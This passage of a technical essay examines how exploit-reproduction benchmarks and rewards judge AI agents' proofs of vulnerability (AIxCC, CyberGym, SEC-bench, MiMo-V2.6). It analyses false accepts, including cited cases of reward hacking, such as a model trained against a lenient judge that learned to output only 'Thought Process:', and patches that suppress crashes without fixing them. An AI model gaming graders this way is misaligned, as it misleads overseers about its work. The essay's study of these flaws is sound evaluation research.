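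DARPA wanted systems that would be useful to software maintainers. A patch was therefore worth up to six points and a PoV only up to two, since a PoV shows a problem without fixing it. The standard of proof was also lower than in 2016. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that enables "a harness-reachable crash". Teams did not have to show control over the program or steal a secret, and an input that made the program run out of memory or time could also score.

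The organisers dropped two earlier requirements for the final. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes a format in which each PoV had to come with a "proof of understanding". In the semifinal, a sanitizer had to cause the crash.

A PoV submission in the final contained six items:

- the challenge, which fixed the source code of the target
- the name of the harness
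- the sanitizer, if the harness needed one
- the fuzzing engine, which was always libFuzzer
- the processor architecture, which was always 64-bit x86
- the bytes to pass to the harness

These are the parts of the formula Trigger(h, san, I, S), plus the build settings. In practice, the team could choose only the harness, the sanitizer and the input bytes. DARPA's servers then repeated the run with the organisers' own tools.

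In 2016 the PoV reached its target over a network connection, much as an outside attacker's input would. In 2025 a test harness passed the input to the code, so a crash no longer showed that anyone could reach the flaw in a finished product.

In some challenges, teams had to examine a whole project. In others, called delta scans, they received a project and a proposed change, and the input had to crash the changed version but not the original. The flaw could be in old code if the change made it reachable, for example by altering the configuration to switch on a faulty function that nothing had used before.

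The rules sorted PoVs by what happened when the organisers replayed them:

| Result of the replay | Points | Effect on the team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable crash, new flaw | up to 2 | improves it |
| Reliable crash, flaw the team has already proved | none extra | none |
| Reliable crash, but the fault is only in the harness | 0 | none |
| No reliable crash | 0 | lowers it |

A crash had to demonstrate a problem in the project's source code. Under this rule, neither the empty file that crashes the toy's standalone harness nor the libaom crash caused by a wrong image format would score. DARPA reserved the right to have people review submissions after the round.

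DARPA's decision not to penalise harness crashes seems fair, because the organisers supplied the harnesses and teams that reported such crashes were correct that the harness had failed. Teams had nothing to gain from submitting crashes they knew came from the harness, though the rule might have encouraged them to submit doubtful ones.

### The scoring formulas

A PoV that passed these checks was worth 2τ points. The factor τ depended on when the team sent it:

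τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

In DARPA's 2025 final, the time multiplier applied to a proof's score fell from 1 at the start of a challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. Teams had 12 hours to scan a whole project and six for a delta scan, which covered a specific code change.

The organisers then added up the points for PoVs, patches and other work on the challenge, and multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier:

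AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate submissions. The rules treated some submissions, such as duplicate PoVs, as neutral and left them out of the calculation.

For example, a team that sends a valid PoV six hours into a 12-hour challenge has half the time remaining, so τ = 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 and the PoV is worth 1.5 points. If half of the team's submissions on that challenge are accurate, AM = 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, and the PoV contributes 1.5 × 0.9375, or about 1.41 points.

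The fourth power makes the penalty small for a few mistakes and severe for many:

| Accurate share (r) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0.9375 |
| 40% | 0.8704 |
| 20% | 0.5904 |
| 10% | 0.3439 |
| 1% | 0.0394 |

A team with nine accurate submissions and one inaccurate one would lose about 0.1% of its score for the challenge by adding another inaccurate one. A team with five of each would lose about 2.8%. A careful team therefore risked little by submitting an input it was unsure about. A team that submitted a hundred guesses, only one of which crashed the program, would lose 96% of its points.

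The multiplier decided second place. Zhang and colleagues report that Theori, a security company, finished with 210.7 points after losing 16.3 to inaccuracy, while Trail of Bits finished with 219.4 after losing 0.6. Without the penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by seven points. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate, so bad patches were probably the main reason for its penalty. Because the multiplier applied to the whole challenge, bad patches also reduced the value of Theori's PoVs.

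### Which crashes are the same flaw

A team could score only once for each flaw, so the organisers had to determine whether two PoVs triggered the same one. This is called deduplication, and neither of the two main methods is reliable on its own.

A checker can compare crash signatures, usually the error type and the top functions on the call stack. Suppose a library has one function that reads records from files and another that reads them from network packets, and both call the toy's copy_record. The same missing check would produce two call stacks, and a checker that includes the caller in the signature would count two flaws. If copy_record is the only function in the signature, the checker will count this flaw and any other overflow in that function as one.

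The alternative is to group PoVs by the fix that stops them. The checker repairs one flaw, rebuilds the program and replays all the PoVs. Those that no longer crash the program belong to that flaw. In the example, the line that compares n with 8 stops both crashes, so the checker correctly concludes that they have one cause. But this only works if the fix is narrow, because a patch that repairs several flaws at once makes them look like one.

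DARPA combined both approaches with others. In its guide, it called the second "designed-patch deduplication", which presumably means that the organisers used the patches they had prepared for the planted flaws. They would have had no such patch for a flaw unknown before the competition.

If a team sent several PoVs for the same flaw, only the last one counted. A PoV sent immediately earned two points, but if the team sent another for the same flaw just before the deadline, the new one replaced the first and earned only one point. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven teams removed duplicates themselves and submitted each new PoV as soon as they could.

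Duplicates did not reduce accuracy because the organisers used them to test patches. To score, a patch had to stop every PoV that any team or the organisers had produced for the flaw. One example in DARPA's guide has five PoVs for a single flaw, four from three teams and one from the organisers. A patch that stops only its own team's PoV may block one path to the flaw and leave others open.

If the organisers mistook two flaws for one during deduplication, a correct patch for the first would fail because it did not stop PoVs for the second. Since a patch passed when the crashes stopped, teams might also have been tempted to hide a crash instead of fixing its cause. DARPA's rules allowed disqualification for patches that kept the sanitizer from detecting an error, for instance by starting a separate process.

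### What the systems found

The organisers prepared 53 challenges from real projects. Five had no harness and were not scored. The other 48 came from 24 projects and contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers planted most of these by hand, modelling them on old bugs but writing new ones so that language models could not recall them from training data. A few were real flaws found during preparation or in unreported OSS-Fuzz results. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, so teams could score on them only by finding something new.

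After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 flaws ordinary fuzzing could find. They ran several fuzzers in parallel that shared useful inputs, with 16 processor cores per harness and a six-hour limit. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The test was easier than the competition because the fuzzers ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw, while the teams had to divide their computers among as many as 55 harnesses for one project.

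The competing systems found 22 of the flaws that the fuzzers missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in delta scans, where a language model can use the proposed change to decide where to look. Some required inputs that random changes to a file rarely produce, such as a valid PDF form or data that the program must first decompress. A model can read the code that parses the format and write a script that produces a suitable file. Both the fuzzers and the competing systems missed seven flaws. Two were in curl, a tool for transferring data, and required correctly encrypted or scrambled input, which language models tended to get wrong.

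The teams also found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten projects and patched 12 of them. Every team found at least one. Of the ten flaws in C projects, four were signed integer overflows, which UBSan reports even when they do no visible harm, and two were buffer overflows. Most of the flaws in Java projects made the program run out of stack space or memory. Few of the inputs that triggered these 25 flaws would have scored under the 2016 rules.

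### Where the verdicts diverged

Because a PoV that did not cause a crash reduced a team's accuracy, the systems tested their inputs before submitting them. This protected the teams' scores only if their test results matched the organisers'. Zhang and colleagues found several flaws for which the results differed, and in most of these cases the team threw away a valid PoV or never produced one.

One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashed the program only the second time the input was run. It was a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. The first run probably left behind a pointer to memory it had already released, and the second run released that memory again. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have seen the crash. Several systems ran the input only once, got no crash and discarded it. Running it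 again in a fresh process would probably not have triggered the crash either.

A flaw in dav1d, a video decoder, was a signed integer overflow, which UBSan detects but ASan does not. Teams could choose the sanitizer on the submission form, but only Trail of Bits handled this flaw successfully. The other teams could have had an input that triggered the overflow without knowing it.

The networking program shadowsocks-libev contained five buffer overflows in one large function that reads JSON, a text format for data. All five had the same error type and function name and differed only in line number. Several teams' deduplication treated them as one bug, so the teams submitted a PoV for one and held back the rest. They lost up to two points for each flaw they held back.

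These could be counted as five flaws or as one. The organisers planted five, and a programmer has to correct the code in five places. But the same mistake appears in each place, and three teams' patches also fixed overflows for which they had no PoV. Including the line number in the signature would have separated the five, but it would split other single bugs into several, because one missing check can cause crashes on many different lines.

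Timeouts are harder still because the call stack only shows where the program was when time ran out, and the same input may produce a different stack on the next run. One harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, contained four timeout flaws, which the teams could not easily tell apart, and two flaws that exhausted memory. The fuzzer also kept hitting the same easily triggered timeout before it could reach deeper flaws. A team could have patched that flaw and continued with the repaired program, but none tried this during the competition, and they found very few of the six flaws.

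A mismatch could also arise before the replay. One challenge from libavif, an image library, used a harness that started its own fuzzer, and some PDFBox challenges downloaded their own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer. Systems built for the standard OSS-Fuzz arrangement failed to set up these challenges properly, even though ordinary fuzzing could find some of the flaws.

The system built by Lacrosse, the team that finished last, generated more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw and then crashed because it ran out of resources. The organisers did not dispute any of these PoVs, and duplicates carried no accuracy penalty. But together they could earn at most two points, and Lacrosse's final PoV score was 1.5. The number of crashing inputs is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws a system has found.

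### Thirteen reports without a PoV

During the final, the organisers also sent the teams 13 reports like those produced by static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it. Each report named a type of flaw and a place in the code, and the teams had to decide whether it was correct. Eight of the 13 were valid. A right answer was worth up to one point, and a wrong one reduced the team's accuracy.

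Team Atlanta (the overall winner), Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on PoVs. They marked a report as correct if one of their PoVs caused a crash that matched it, and otherwise usually gave no answer. Fuzzing Brain also let a language model confirm a report without a matching PoV, but never reject one. Of the 13 reports, Team Atlanta answered 8, Trail of Bits 1 and Fuzzing Brain 7.

This method could confirm a report but not refute one, since a failed search does not show that no triggering input exists. The best possible result was eight reports answered correctly and five left unanswered.

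The answers the teams did give were mostly right. Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain made no mistakes, but Atlanta matched PoVs to two of the invalid reports. Atlanta's crashes could still have been genuine, because at least four of the five invalid reports concerned challenges that also contained a real flaw. A team could therefore have a working PoV for the project and wrongly conclude that it confirmed the report. Atlanta used a language model to compare the report with the crash log and the surrounding code, which required judgement even though replaying the PoV did not.

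Other teams asked a language model to judge the reports directly, so they could also answer "incorrect". The team 42-b3yond-6ug got 10 of the 13 right and Shellphish got nine. A team that called every report valid would have got eight.

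## CyberGym: running the input before and after the fix

Team Atlanta had a language model compare a crash with a written report to decide whether the crash confirmed it. CyberGym, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, instead runs the input on two versions of the program. Each of its 1,507 tasks concerns a flaw that developers have already fixed. A PoV passes if it crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it.

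OSS-Fuzz found all of the flaws, which come from 188 open-source projects, most of them written in C or C++. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, receives the unfixed source code and a description of the flaw. It has to produce a single input file that triggers the flaw. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words, while the median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code. The agent can send trial inputs to a server, which runs them on the unfixed program and returns the exit code and output. In the main task, the agent doesn't receive the fixed version or any results from running it.

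### Building the tasks

OSS-Fuzz re-tests each known crash once a day, so when a crash no longer occurs, the fix should be among the previous day's commits. Wang and colleagues find the fix with a binary search like the one ClusterFuzz uses to find the change that introduced a bug. At each step, they run OSS-Fuzz's original input, the reference PoV, until they find the first commit at which it no longer causes a crash. They then run the reference PoV on the versions before and after the fix to confirm that the two behave differently.

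The search assumes that the crash stopped because someone fixed the flaw, but ARVO's developers found that changes to a harness or to build settings had also made crashes disappear. CyberGym takes 1,368 of its tasks from ARVO's dataset and the other 139, which are more recent, directly from OSS-Fuzz.

The description comes from the developer's commit message for the fix. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrites the message to describe the flaw without explaining the repair. It also discards tasks whose message has too little detail or covers several fixes. Two of the benchmark's authors checked 150 tasks that had passed this filter and found six whose descriptions gave too little information to locate the flaw.

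An agent can attempt each task with more or less information:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | the unfixed code |
| 1 (the main task) | the unfixed code and the description |
| 2 | all of the above, and the sanitizer's report from the reference PoV |
| 3 | all of the above, and the fix and the fixed code |

Level 0 resembles a search for unknown flaws, although the agent scores only if it happens to trigger the one the developers fixed. Level 3 resembles the work of an attacker who studies a newly published fix to attack machines that have not installed it.

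### The four possible results

Each of the two runs either crashes or does not, which gives four combinations:

| Before the fix | After the fix | Verdict | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Pass | The input triggers the described flaw. Or it triggers another flaw that the newer version no longer has or no longer reaches, or the crash is flaky. |
| Crash | Crash | Fail | The input triggers another flaw, or a fault in the harness, that both versions share. Or it triggers the described flaw and the fix is incomplete. |
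| No crash | No crash | Fail | The input never reaches the flaw, the sanitizer does not detect the error, or the crash is flaky. |
| No crash | Crash | Fail | The fix introduced a new flaw, or it lets the input get further into the program and reach an old one. Or the crash is flaky. |

An input that causes a crash only some of the time can produce the result in any row. As in Google's test of proposed changes, a flaw present in both versions may happen to crash only the version before the fix. If the checker runs each version once, such an input passes up to 25% of the time. Replaying each input several times would reduce this risk.

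In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a strong model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, one attempt of up to four hours at each task. Its final input crashed only the unfixed version in 1,286 tasks (85.3%) and both versions in 149. In the remaining 72, either its input did not crash the unfixed version or it submitted nothing.

The scoring code in this run checked only exit codes and treated a timeout as "no crash". An input could therefore pass by making the fixed version hang. It could also pass without a sanitizer report, and ten of the 1,286 did. Most such inputs made the program run out of memory or fail an assertion, a check that programmers add to stop the program when something is wrong.

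### What the check caught

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the agents produced 759 PoVs that crashed the fixed version, across 60 projects. A checker that ran only the unfixed version would probably have accepted most of them. The number may be partly due to the agents' instructions, which were to stop as soon as an input crashed the unfixed program. An agent that triggered the wrong flaw had no result from the fixed version that would have revealed the mistake.

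Wang and colleagues then ran these 759 PoVs on the latest version of each program, and 35 of them still caused a crash. After analysing the crashes by hand and removing duplicates, they identified nine previously unknown flaws. On average, the flaws had been in the code for at least 969 days.

Some of the other crashes came from incomplete fixes. To find them, the researchers compared each PoV's crash report from the fixed version with the reference PoV's report from the unfixed version, and inspected the most similar pairs by hand. They found 18 incomplete fixes in 15 projects. One was in GDAL, a library for geographic data, which crashed on corrupted JPEG images because it had not supplied all the error-handling functions that the JPEG library needed. The maintainers fixed this in three commits, and CyberGym had taken its fixed version from the first. In all 18 tasks, Wang and colleagues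 replaced the fixed version with the earliest version that completely removes the flaw.

The differential check works only for flaws that someone has already fixed. The same researchers also had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects, where GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. With no later version to compare against, they had to examine the crashes by hand, and they confirmed 25 distinct, previously unknown flaws.

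### Wrong verdicts

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its AI models, rejects this kind of check as a training reward. Xiaomi objects that the checker rejects correct PoVs when a fix is incomplete, that unrelated changes between the two versions can reverse a verdict, and that many of CyberGym's descriptions are too broad or wrong. Xiaomi instead compares the type and location of the crash with those of a known crash. Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 tasks for such problems, and their results support all three objections.

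The clearest example of an incomplete fix comes from rawspeed, a library that reads raw photo files from cameras. While decompressing a row of pixels, the library could refer to a pixel beyond the end of the row. The developers added the missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but didn't add it to the matching code for green pixels until a later commit. GLM-5.3's PoV crashed the unfixed version at the same place as the reference PoV. It also crashed the fixed version, apparently through the code for green pixels, so the benchmark rejected it.

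Ding and Wu flagged 217 tasks (14%) in which the fixed version seems to retain some or all of the flaw. That is twelve times the number that Wang and colleagues corrected, but Wang and colleagues could find an incomplete fix only if an agent's input happened to trigger the part of the flaw that remained. The figure of 217 is an estimate, because a language model assigned most of the audit's labels by reading the code. When people reviewed 25 tasks that it had placed in the main category of incomplete fixes and overly broad descriptions, they overturned two. An incomplete fix does not make a task impossible, because many inputs trigger only the part that the developers repaired. GLM-5.3 passed 72% of the tasks in that category.

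An unrelated change can also cause the opposite error, in which the benchmark accepts an input that doesn't trigger the intended flaw. In a task from HarfBuzz, a library that arranges the letters of a font into text, the intended flaw is in the code that reads one kind of substitution table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the font reader, where the code used an index without checking it. The newer version also included a separate fix for that index, so the crash disappeared and the benchmark accepted the PoV.

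The same error can occur when the fix is the only change. Suppose the toy function called a logging routine just before the copy, and that routine crashed whenever the length byte was 200. An input with that length byte would crash the program before it reached the overflow. The fix rejects any length above 8, so the fixed function would return before calling the logging routine. The input would no longer crash the program, so it would pass without having triggered the overflow. *PoCo* (2025), which describes an agent that writes exploits for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), calls a similar problem "coincidental invalidation". Its manual analysis found no cases.

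Vague descriptions are harder to classify, because it is unclear what the agent should have done. Xiaomi gives the example "buffer overflow in libxml2". CyberGym has 38 tasks from libxml2, a library for reading XML files, and a description like this could fit several flaws. Ding and Wu found 27 tasks in which the description also fits a second flaw present in both versions. An agent could follow such a description exactly, trigger the second flaw and fail.

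In another 110 tasks, the description and the fix both concern a different flaw from the one the reference PoV triggers. For example, one description from Perfetto, a tool for recording what a computer is doing, is about a function's return values, but the reference PoV crashes the program in an unrelated part of the code. These tasks make up 7% of the benchmark, which is plausible because most of the data comes from ARVO, whose developers estimate that it identifies the wrong fix about one time in ten.

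Agents cannot run CyberGym's compiled program under a debugger, but they can submit inputs to it and read its output. Wang and colleagues also saw agents compile the source code themselves. Xiaomi therefore seems to overstate the problem when it complains in its report that CyberGym withholds the compiled program and so restricts agents to reading source code.

### How often the PoV triggers the wrong flaw

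To estimate how much these errors affect a score, Ding and Wu tried to determine which flaw each of GLM-5.3's crashing inputs had triggered. They assumed the flaw was the same if the input passed the differential check and its crash had the same error type and top three project functions as the reference crash. In almost all the other cases, a language model read the crash reports and source code and looked for a common cause.

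| Result of the two runs | Intended flaw | Another flaw | Not enough evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only before the fix | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Crash before and after | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |

Counting only passes that triggered the intended flaw lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Adding the 20 inputs that apparently triggered the intended flaw but failed the differential check raises it to 80.1%. On these figures, the benchmark overstated this model's success by about five percentage points. But nobody has independently checked the language model's verdicts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

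Many of the 89 wrong-flaw passes were probably not the agent's fault. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of the 110 tasks whose description and fix concern a different flaw. In 28 of those 70, its input did not trigger the reference flaw but may well have triggered the one in the description. But 39 of the 1,052 passes on tasks where the audit had found nothing wrong were also wrong-flaw passes, so correcting the descriptions and fixes would not remove every false accept.

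### Trivial inputs

The differential check rejects a trivial input that crashes both versions, such as an empty file that exposes a fault in the harness. A task can still be too easy. If an empty file triggers the described flaw, the checker correctly accepts it as a valid PoV, even though the agent that submitted it has shown very little skill.

The toy program would be a task of this kind. A file of 300 random bytes triggers its overflow whenever the first byte is between 9 and 255, which happens 96% of the time. The same file does not crash the fixed program. So an agent could pass by submitting random data without reading any code.

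CyberGym's results suggest that most of its tasks are harder than this. Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks grouped by the length of the reference PoV. Both models did best when the reference PoV was shorter than ten bytes. On tasks with a reference PoV longer than 100 bytes, which make up 65.7% of the benchmark, they succeeded only about 10% of the time. A long PoV usually means the program expects a complicated file format, so the agent has to get many details right before the input reaches the flaw. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a much shorter input might trigger the same flaw.

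The level 0 results support the same conclusion. Without a description, an agent using GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 9% with one. Its success rate without a description was also 3.5% (five of 142) on flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so memorised reports probably do not explain its successes. If simple inputs were enough for a large share of the tasks, the agent would probably have done better without a description. But it may not have tried such inputs, and its instructions to stop at the first crash could have ended some attempts too early.

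A direct test would be to run a fixed set of trivial inputs through every task and count how many pass:

- an empty file
- files of random bytes in several lengths
- the sample files that come with each project, such as the images an image library uses for its own tests

The sample files matter because many programs reject random data after a few bytes. A sample image gets past the first checks and reaches code deep inside the library. The tester should take the samples from the unfixed version, since developers often add the crashing input to a project's tests when they fix a flaw.

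This control would take little compute. Testing an empty file and ten random ones on both versions in all 1,507 tasks would take 33,154 runs, which a single machine could finish in about nine hours at one second each. By comparison, Wang and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one leading model on the full benchmark at about $3,000, even with its extended reasoning turned off. If the trivial inputs passed 5% of the tasks, readers would know that an agent could score 5% without understanding any of the code, and the organisers could remove those tasks or report them separately.

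No one appears to have published figures for such a control on CyberGym. The closest evidence is anecdotal and comes from one failed attempt at a task from Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic. The agent submitted a one-character file, a five-character file, a sample traffic recording and ten megabytes of zeros, and none of them crashed the program.

In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) ran a similar control on a different benchmark of 102 scripts that attempt to reproduce published vulnerabilities. Many of the scripts report their own success. Chen replaced the attack with harmless input in 19 cases, and seven still reported the vulnerability. Chen also ran 30 cases against a patched version, and 20 still produced the signal meant to prove the flaw. One script passed a null pointer directly to a function in OpenSSL, which would crash any version of the library.

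These rates do not apply to CyberGym, because Chen's scripts could call the faulty function directly and report their own result, whereas a CyberGym agent supplies only an input file and a separate server runs the program on it. But the scripts had looked convincing until someone tried harmless input, so the same control is worth running on CyberGym.

### From 18% to 85%

The best result that Wang and colleagues reported on the full benchmark was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4 running in OpenHands, an open-source framework for AI agents. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with extended reasoning, but on a random subset of 300 tasks. Anthropic's system-card figures for later models cover all 1,507 tasks, with one attempt at each:

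| Model | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 1,507 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning (2025) | 300 | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,507 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,507 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,507 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 1,507 | 83.1% |
| GLM-5.3 (November 2026) | 1,507 | 85.3% |

The last figure comes from Ding and Wu's run. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that collected published CyberGym scores, warns against directly comparing results from the full benchmark with those from the subset. The agents also had different amounts of time and money. The runs by Wang and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, while GLM-5.3 had four hours per task and no limit on steps. Larger budgets therefore explain some of the improvement, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 18% to 85%.

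With scores this high, errors in the benchmark matter more than they did when the best scores were around 20%. GLM-5.3 passed about 34 more tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, but it apparently passed 89 tasks by triggering the wrong flaw, so the two scores do not show which model is better at reproducing vulnerabilities. Anthropic highlights other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in its summary of cyber results for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

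### CyberGym-E2E: comparing with the agent's own fix

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, changed both the task and the check. The agent receives a project's code without a description and has to find a flaw, produce a PoV and write a fix. The benchmark has 920 tasks from 139 projects and tests each answer in stages:

1. The agent's PoV must crash the original program.
2. The crash must stop after the checker applies the agent's fix.
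3. The project's own tests must still pass.
4. The checker runs the reference PoV on the agent's fixed version to see whether that crash has stopped too.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three stages. The fourth shows whether the agent found the flaw that the benchmark's makers intended, but passing it is not required.

The two versions now differ only by the agent's fix. An incomplete fix by the original developers can no longer cause a correct PoV to fail, and neither can a vague description, since there isn't one. Unrelated commits cannot affect the comparison either. In exchange, success no longer means that the agent reproduced a particular flaw. These are the percentages of tasks in which agents passed each stage and all the earlier ones, with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task:

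| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.9% of the tasks but stopped the reference crash in only 22.2%. In about two-thirds of its successes, it had found and fixed a different bug. An agent can easily trigger an unrelated crash in these projects, so a crash on the unfixed version alone would be poor evidence for a specific report.

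The check depends on the quality of the agent's fix. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the fixes only added a guard at the point of the crash and left the underlying flaw. Such a fix stops the agent's own PoV and usually breaks no tests, so it counts as a success. The PoV is still evidence of a real crash, but stopping the crash does not show that the agent understood its cause.

### SEC-bench: requiring the same sanitizer error

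*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) judges a PoV without using the fixed version. The benchmark contains 200 flaws from 29 projects, taken from public vulnerability records. The agent receives a description that includes a sanitizer report, and its PoV counts only if the sanitizer reports the correct type of error at the expected locations. The best agent tested succeeded in 18.0% of the tasks.

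This rule would probably have given the right result in both CyberGym cases above. The rawspeed PoV crashed the unfixed program at the expected place, so it would pass even though the fix was incomplete. The HarfBuzz PoV crashed in the wrong part of the library, so it would fail. The rule would also reject most crashes from unrelated flaws, but not those that produced the same error in the same place.

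But one flaw can cause crashes in several places. In a task from mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language, GLM-5.3's PoV and the reference PoV crashed the program at different points. Both crashes happened because the program had moved a block of memory while another part of the code still held a pointer to the old location. The differential check accepted GLM-5.3's PoV, which a strict comparison of crash locations would have rejected.

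Ding and Wu's data suggest that this would happen often. Of the 1,187 passing PoVs that they judged to have triggered the intended flaw, only 782 matched the reference crash in error type and top three functions. A checker that required this match would have rejected the other 405, about a third of the valid PoVs. SEC-bench may lose fewer, because its agents see the sanitizer report and can aim for the same crash. Comparing only the top function would also reject fewer valid PoVs, but would be more likely to accept a PoV that triggers a different flaw in that function.

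## MiMo-V2.6: a replayed crash as a training reward

SEC-bench scores an agent by the type and location of the crash it causes. In October 2026, Xiaomi described using a similar rule to train its MiMo-V2.6 models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. A false accept on a benchmark adds one undeserved point to a score, but during training it also makes the model more likely to produce the same kind of wrong input again.

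Xiaomi trained two models this way, Pro with 1.02 trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. Their reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Each training step covered 1,568 tasks, mostly programming, with 16 attempts at each. Security tasks made up 4%, or about 63 tasks and 1,000 attempts per step, which is too many for people to check by hand.

### The task and the rule

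In each security task, the agent must reproduce a flaw from OSS-Fuzz, which Xiaomi chose because it has tens of thousands of confirmed cases. Xiaomi builds the harness and gives it to the agent along with the project's source code at the commit named in the report. The agent can run the harness under a debugger, inspect the program's memory, and change its input in response.

The checker takes the type of error and the topmost project function on the call stack from the sanitizer's report on the original crash. An attempt earns the reward only if its own crash matches both.

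For the toy PoV, the crash type is heap-buffer-overflow. The first line of the stack is `__asan_memcpy`, which belongs to the sanitizer, so the checker moves down one line to `copy_record`. Comparing two short pieces of text takes almost no time, and the same report always produces the same verdict.

Xiaomi also writes the task description from the original report, so the agent knows which error to cause and in which function. This prevents a problem in some CyberGym tasks, where the description and the check concerned different flaws. It also makes the task easier, because the agent doesn't have to locate the flaw and can compare its own crash with the description before submitting.

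### Why a language model does not judge the crash

In addition to rejecting CyberGym's differential check, Xiaomi rejected using a language model as judge because the model gave different verdicts on the same PoV in different runs. If two of the 16 attempts at a task submitted the same file, such a judge might reward only one, and the training program would treat that attempt as better even though the inputs were identical.

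Xiaomi gives no figures for how often this happened. Having a judge vote several times can reduce its inconsistency, but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested a judge of this kind. One language model wrote new tests to catch wrong bug fixes, and another voted three times on whether each test would catch a particular wrong fix. When Rajan ran the tests, the judge turned out to be wrong in 16 of the 42 cases (38%) where it had predicted that a test would catch the wrong fix. The sample included only tests that accepted the correct fix, which excluded the most obviously broken ones.

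Model judges also tend to err toward accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. In another study, the judge tended to approve any response that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against that judge, 94% of the model's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

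The second kind of failure is a stronger reason to avoid a model judge than the inconsistency Xiaomi mentions, because a grading mistake that the trained model can learn to cause does much more damage in training than random disagreement. Xiaomi still uses language models to grade work for which it has no simple rule, such as office documents and web design.

### Results

The table compares the new models with their predecessor and with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest rival that Xiaomi lists on the last three tests. All scores are percentages.

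| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| CyberGym, corrected by Xiaomi | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

MiMo Cyber Bench is Xiaomi's own test, and Xiaomi does not explain why the older model scored zero. On CyberGym, Xiaomi used its own matching method to correct the tasks it considered faulty. Its scores of 94% and 95% are therefore not comparable with the 85.3% that Ding and Wu measured for GLM-5.3 on the original benchmark.

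The models do best at triggering a known flaw, which is what the reward measured. They do much worse on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn a flaw into a working attack. The reward is only one possible reason for these results. Both models also learned from examples of agents at work before reinforcement learning, and afterwards Xiaomi combined the skills of several specialised models in a further stage of training.

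Xiaomi's open release includes about 1,000 vulnerability tasks with their rule-based checker, and a nine-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi trained on security tasks alone. Xiaomi tested this model on a smaller version of its in-house benchmark. The original model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 5.7. Imitating examples generated by MiMo raised the score to 31.3, and reinforcement learning with the checker's reward added a smaller gain, bringing it to 47.0.

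The test tasks follow the same distribution as the training tasks. If Xiaomi scored them with the same rule, a model that had learned to pass without triggering the reported bug would have improved its test score too. Xiaomi also doesn't report repeating the training with only the reward changed, so it is unclear whether matching type and function works better than a differential check, or even than accepting any crash.

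### How random errors weaken a reward

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task in a share s of its attempts. The checker wrongly accepts a share α of the failures and wrongly rejects a share β of the successes. If the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for any other, the expected reward is

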